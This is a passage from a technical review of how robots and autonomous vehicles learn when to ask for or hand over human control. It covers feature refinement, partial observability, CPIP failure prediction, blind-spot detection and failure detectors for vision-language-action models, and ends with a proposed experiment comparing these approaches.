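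| Features in the planner | States per intersection | Average answers per state |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 80 | 6 |
| Weather and time of day added | 480 | 1 |
| All six added | 7,680 | 0.06 |

The planner's state also includes the level of autonomy the car has just used. There are four levels, so the planner has four times as many states as the table shows.

The extra planning may be a smaller problem than it appears from these numbers. Basich and colleagues used LRTDP (labeled real-time dynamic programming), an algorithm that starts from the car's current state and concentrates on the states it could reach from there. If it is snowing and the snow will last the whole trip, the algorithm never has to consider states with sun or rain. This doesn't help with features that can change during the trip, such as whether there is a vehicle behind the car.

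The shortage of answers is harder to avoid. A random forest, the feedback profile used in the 2022 tests, can help by pooling answers from different states. It can learn from several intersections that Cautious takes over on snowy nights, then apply this to an intersection the car has never visited at night. But refinement checks states for unpredictability one at a time, and each check needs several answers about the same state and action.

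The number of candidates grows fastest if the robot has to test features in combination. Increasing the number of inactive features from 20 to 600 raises the number of sets of up to three features from 1,350 to about 36 million.

### Why pixels are not ready-made features

Adding every pixel of a camera image to the robot's model, to supply all the missing features at once, would create far too many states. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, adding them all would multiply the number of states by a number with nearly 79,000 digits.

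A more basic problem is that a pixel has no fixed meaning. "Door type" refers to the same thing in every record, but a pixel that shows a pull handle in one photograph may show the wall in the next because the robot stopped slightly further left. No single pixel is likely to predict the person's answers, so a method that ranks features one at a time would be of little use.

Treating each whole image as a state would also fail. The robot would almost never see exactly the same image twice, so each state would have only one answer. A single answer cannot be inconsistent, so refinement would never find a state to split.

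The robot therefore needs a way to turn pixels into a few quantities that keep their meaning from one image to the next. In 2020, Basich and colleagues proposed replacing the additive model in the feedback profile with a convolutional neural network, which can detect the same visual pattern wherever it appears in an image. They thought such a network might find discriminators directly in the camera data, though they expected noisier data and much more computation.

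Their 2021 and 2022 experiments used ready-made features and did not test this proposal.

The proposal also leaves open the difficult step of dividing "closed door" into separate states, which refinement requires. A network trained on photographs of closed doors could learn to predict the person's answer, and a designer could split its predictions at 50% into two states, "probably approved" and "probably refused". The robot could plan with these states, but the new feature would only be a forecast of the answer, and nobody could tell from it whether the network was responding to the handle or the paint. Forty answers are also very few for training a network, which typically has thousands or millions of adjustable weights.

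### When the robot is unsure which state it is in

Competence-aware systems assume that the robot always knows its current state, but a camera often leaves the state uncertain. For example, an estimate based on its images may give a 70% chance that a door is a push door. Researchers call this partial observability, and Basich and colleagues identify two obstacles to handling it.

The first is that the robot doesn't know which state the feedback belongs to. If the person refuses, the robot could record the refusal under push doors or under pull doors. It could also divide each answer between the two in proportion to their probabilities, but this would blur the record. Suppose that half the doors are push doors, that the camera always gives one type a 70% chance and is right to favor it 70% of the time, and that the person is right 95% of the time. The robot's estimate of the approval rate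 for push doors would then be

0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.05 ≈ 0.57,

where 0.58 is the share of the push-door record that really comes from push doors. The true rate is 0.95.

The refusal is evidence that the door is a pull door, so a robot that knew the person's habits could use it to correct the record. But the robot is still trying to learn those habits. A statistical method called expectation maximization can estimate both the door's type and the person's habits by alternating between them, although it would usually need more answers if the images were unclear.

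The second obstacle is that competence has no definition for a door that is 70% likely to be a push door. With the costs from the driving simulation, and with unsupervised opening ruled out, supervision would cost an average of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.

Asking first would cost 5.9 and handing over would cost 10, so supervision is the best choice, even though it is the wrong level for either type of door. Basich and colleagues suggest defining competence by what the robot observes instead of by its true state, and they describe this extension to uncertain states as the main direction for future work.

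### Predicting failure without listing its causes

A robot may not need to know what is unusual about a place to predict that it will fail there. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) base a method on this idea in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*. They point out that a collision can have many sources, such as a wall with no visible texture, an object too small to detect, or something hidden from view. Designers cannot list them all, and they differ from building to building.

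The planner needs estimates of how likely the robot is to fail on each stretch of its route and how serious a failure would be. It doesn't need a list of features. Designers can instead list the kinds of failure, which are few and depend on the robot's job rather than the building.

Rabiee and colleagues see weaknesses in two alternatives. A robot that counts its failures at each location has to fail there before it can learn, and the counts are useless in a new building. The original competence-aware system needs a curated list of features that might be related to failure. However, Basich and Zilberstein helped develop both methods, and the University of Texas at Austin presents introspective perception and planning with levels of autonomy as parts of one project. The two approaches could therefore work together.

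The method, known as CPIP, uses a map of locations joined by routes. Each route has a travel time and a probability for each of two kinds of failure. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task. After a lesser failure, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, the robot can continue with help. As the robot drives, it repeats three steps:

1. It estimates distances by comparing the images from two cameras. A convolutional network then predicts which patches of the image have wrong distance estimates. During training, a separate depth camera supplies the correct distances, so no person has to label the images.
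2. A second network takes the image with everything masked except the suspect patches, and predicts the probability of each kind of navigation failure. A third network does this for each patch separately. The robot accepts a warning only if both networks support it. Both learn from logs of earlier drives in which a person had to intervene.
3. The robot updates the failure probability of the route it is on and makes a new plan if necessary.

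The masking in the second step prevents the network from memorizing the training building. In the third step, the robot combines the new prediction p with its previous estimate b and its starting estimate b₀ to get the updated estimate b′:

log[b′/(1 − b′)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log[b/(1 − b)] − log[b₀/(1 − b₀)].

An actual failure enters the same formula with a fixed probability. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% chance of failure on every route, and the networks twice predict a 70% chance on one of them. The first prediction raises the estimate to 70%, and the second to 99.8%. The formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence, but two images of the same shiny wall are not, so the robot could easily become overconfident.

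Rabiee and colleagues tested the method in places where it had not been trained: a simulated city, a 60-square-meter indoor maze, and a whole floor of a building, where a wheeled Husky robot drove more than 1.5 kilometers. They compared it with a robot that counted its past failures on each route.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, CPIP | Completed, counting failures | Failures avoided, CPIP | Failures avoided, counting failures |
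|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

In the simulated city, 3 failures remained with CPIP and 17 with counting, which is consistent with the paper's claim of a reduction of more than 80%. CPIP also did better than counting in the real-robot tests, though these were small. It finished its tasks about as quickly as a planner that had the true failure probabilities from the start.

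In a separate test in the simulated city, the networks correctly predicted more than 70% of both kinds of failure. Most of the errors involved sources of failure that looked very different from anything in the training data. Designers did not have to list the sources, but the training data still had to include similar ones.

Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict failures directly from the raw images, without first looking for errors in the distance estimates. It did about as well as CPIP in the city where both were trained, but much worse in a new one. Failures are rare and expensive, so the raw-image network had too few examples to learn which parts of an image mattered. This result weakens the case for giving up features altogether. CPIP generalized because its designers chose a useful intermediate step, predicting where the robot misjudges distance, even though they never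 named what caused the errors.

That choice also limits what CPIP can predict. A driver who takes the wheel because traffic is building up behind is clearly dissatisfied, but the car may be judging every distance correctly. CPIP chooses only a route, not a level of autonomy. Rabiee and colleagues mention earlier work in which Gurău and colleagues used images and location to choose a level of autonomy at each moment, but without planning ahead.

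*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies a similar idea over shorter distances. Its planner rejects paths through parts of an image where the vehicle's perception model is likely to be wrong. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

### Learning when to hand over control

A robot can also respond to mixed answers by asking for help instead of trying to resolve them. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study agents that train in a simulator and then work in the real world. In their example, the simulator has no ambulances. A road with an ambulance looks the same to the agent as any other, so the agent keeps driving when it should pull over.

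They call a state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations the state covers. "Closed door" is therefore a blind spot for a robot that tries to open every door, because opening is unacceptable at pull doors.

Under this definition, one correct refusal proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can prove that it isn't. This helps when danger is rare. On the road where the passenger takes over only on snowy nights, which make up 4% of visits, there is a 71% chance of at least one override in 30 visits. A single override would mark the road as a blind spot, whereas refinement would not flag it.

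This causes many false alarms if the person makes mistakes. If someone who is right 95% of the time saw each harmless state 30 times, they would wrongly refuse at least once in 79% of those states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore use expectation maximization to estimate how noisy the labels are. They then train a classifier to predict blind spots in states the agent has not visited, and adjust its probabilities so that the agent can weigh the risk of an error against the burden of asking for help.

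In two simulated games, this method predicted blind spots better than simpler ones. The form of feedback also mattered, because corrections showed the agent directly which of its actions were unacceptable, while a person who only demonstrated the task sometimes never entered the situations where the agent would have gone wrong.

The classifier needs features that tend to occur with ambulances, such as a vehicle's size or color, but it doesn't have to identify the ambulances themselves. The agent could not predict blind spots in new places if they had no relation to anything it could observe.

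The group's next method is closer to refinement. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent can sense the important features but learned to ignore some of them in the simulator. The agent fits a simple model of a person's demonstrated actions to find out which features the person uses. It then removes any feature whose loss doesn't make the model less accurate. Unlike refinement, this gets rid of redundant features, but it can also remove features that matter only as a group.

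The agent next looks for situations where the person would act differently than it would. If one of the features it had been ignoring is present, it marks the situation as one of its own blind spots. Otherwise, it assumes that the person made a random mistake.

It also uses the simulator, where its own choices are reliable, to estimate the person's blind spots. If the person's predicted action would do much worse there than its own, it marks the situation as a blind spot for the person. Control then goes to whoever is less likely to make a dangerous error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found in two test domains that these handovers avoided dangerous errors. Refinement does not check the person for blind spots.

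With a blind-spot model, the robot would ask for help at every closed door until it had a feature that separated the two types of door. This is safe, but the person would have to answer questions about push doors indefinitely.

### Failure warnings for vision-language-action models

Some robots have no list of features for a planner to use. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a large network that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but 30–60% of attempts at unfamiliar ones. Several groups have therefore built detectors that warn when an attempt is going wrong.

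The SAFE detector is a small network that computes a failure score from the numbers in the model's final layer. Its designers had noticed that these numbers fall into a similar range when the model is failing, even in very different tasks. To train the detector, they needed to know only whether each attempt succeeded, not why or when it failed. They used successful attempts to set an alarm threshold that would limit false alarms.

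The researchers estimated how often the detector, SAFE, gives a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On tasks left out of training, SAFE averaged 78% across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, and the best simpler method averaged 74%. One version of SAFE also did best on a real Franka arm, in a test of 13 tasks with 60 attempts at each.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a lightweight detector that combines two signals. One warns earlier and is especially good at noticing when the robot keeps repeating a failed action, but it is less accurate than the other. Neither was reliable on its own, but the combination ranked among the three best methods on nearly all the real and simulated tasks.

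A warning is much more useful if it comes before the failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called VLA-TuG, cutting off each failed attempt at the moment of failure. They had Gemini mark these moments in the videos and counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came in time.

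The table shows the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (LSTM version), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, first robot model | 75% | 48% | 35% |
| LIBERO-10, second robot model | 71% | 47% | 51% |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 68% | 40% | 40% |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of familiar elements | 67% | 47% | 41% |
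| LIBERO-X, new skill | 68% | 39% | 30% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% | 25% |

Some of what both detectors learned carried over to new simulated tasks, and VLA-TuG had its clearest advantage on LIBERO-X when the skill was new. But VLA-TuG scored much lower on new tasks than on familiar ones, and it did only slightly better than chance on the real robot. That test used only eight tasks, with one left out at a time.

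Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected in time. Depending on the limit, their method found no suitable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs. When it found one, both guarantees held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where the theory no longer applies, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those runs. Older methods stayed within their limits in at most 21% of runs on new tasks.

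These guarantees make it possible to work out how much an alarm means. Suppose that the detector catches at least 60% of failures and gives false alarms in at most 20% of successful attempts. If a fraction f of all attempts fail, the share of alarms that are genuine is at least

0.6f / [0.6f + 0.2(1 − f)].

This is 75% for a robot that fails half the time but only 25% for one that fails one time in ten, so as many as three in four of the second robot's alarms could be false. A detector that is useful on an unreliable robot could therefore become a nuisance to the robot's supervisor as the robot improves.

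VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure from a fixed list of ten, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction was up to 79% better than always choosing the most common kind. The measure gives every kind equal weight, so if all ten occurred, this would be an improvement from 10% to about 18%. On the real robot's new tasks, the top prediction was only 8% better than that baseline. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the three most likely kinds to decide whether the robot should stop, retry or hand over control. In demonstrations, they paused the robot after an alarm and nudged its arm toward the right place, but they did not measure how often this worked.

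### What a named feature adds

The main advantage of predicting failure directly is that designers don't have to anticipate its causes. CPIP can react to a reflective surface that nobody thought to list. It also avoids multiplying the number of states, because each route needs only a probability for each kind of failure.

But that probability can mix different conditions, just as "closed door" mixes push and pull doors. A route might be easy when dry but cause trouble when wet because puddles reflect light, and a single number for the route would combine the two. The robot's camera may recognize the puddles once it arrives, but if its planner had "wet" as a feature, the robot could choose another route before setting out. The detectors for vision-language-action models are more limited, because they give a warning only after the attempt has begun.

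A name also lets a person check the robot's reasoning. If a robot reports that it asks for help at red doors, a supervisor can explain that color doesn't matter. If it reports only a 73% chance of failure, the supervisor can't tell what reasoning to correct. CPIP can show which part of an image caused a warning, and VLA-TuG can name a likely kind of failure, but these partial explanations don't include a rule that a person could apply to the next door.

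A failure detector also predicts failure rather than feedback, so, like SkillWrapper, it cannot learn about the driver who dislikes holding up traffic. A similar network trained on approvals and refusals might learn the driver's habit from a rear-facing camera, without anyone defining a feature for trailing vehicles. But it could also learn to rely on a coincidence, and the mistake would be harder to notice without a name for what the network had learned.

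The evidence so far covers different parts of the scaling problem:

| Approach | More states to plan over | Fewer answers per state | More candidates to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Added only a few features, in simulation | Needed fewer answers than a model that could not add features | Tested with at most six candidates |
| SkillWrapper | Planned with a small set of invented predicates | Learned from a few rounds of attempts | Found candidates in photographs, but only ones that affect success |
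| CPIP | Added no features to the planner | Carried over to new buildings | Learned from images, but only about errors in judging distance |
| Blind-spot models | Left the agent's existing policy unchanged | Predicted errors in unvisited states, in simulation | Still need features that go with the errors |
| Detectors for vision-language-action models | Do not plan | Carried over partly to new tasks | Used the model's internal numbers instead of a list |

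### Comparing the approaches on the same feedback

These studies used different robots, tasks and kinds of feedback, so their results don't show which approach is best. A fair comparison would give every method the same feedback. Researchers could send a delivery robot to the doors of one building 1,000 times and have a supervisor approve or refuse each attempt. For each attempt, the robot would store photographs from its front and rear cameras, the values of 600 named features (most of them irrelevant) and the result.

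The researchers would ask the supervisor to refuse if the robot cannot open the door or if someone is waiting behind it. A person waiting there has no effect on whether the door opens. Most of the pull doors in this building would be red, while most in a second building, used for testing, would be blue.

They could then compare five systems:

- refinement with the named features;
- a planner that uses all the named features from the start;
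- a vision-language model that invents features by comparing photographs of approved and refused attempts;
- a network that predicts the supervisor's answer from the photographs without naming anything;
- a network that predicts only whether the robot will fail.

The last system would need some failures to learn from, so the researchers would have to let the robot try a few pull doors under safe conditions.

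The researchers could vary one thing at a time to separate the three problems of scale. They would record planning time as the number of features in the planner grew, test each system after 50, 200 and 1,000 answers, and run refinement on lists of 6, 60 and 600 candidates. The main measures in the second building would be level-optimality and the total burden on the supervisor. The researchers could also show other people each system's explanation for a request and ask whether the robot had learned the right reason.

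The network that predicts only failure should miss the people waiting behind the robot, no matter how much data it has. The network that predicts answers from photographs would probably need the most feedback and might rely on the color of the doors. If that network instead matched refinement in the second building after 200 answers, designers would have little reason to maintain a list of features just to predict feedback. They might still want named features for planning routes and explaining decisions.
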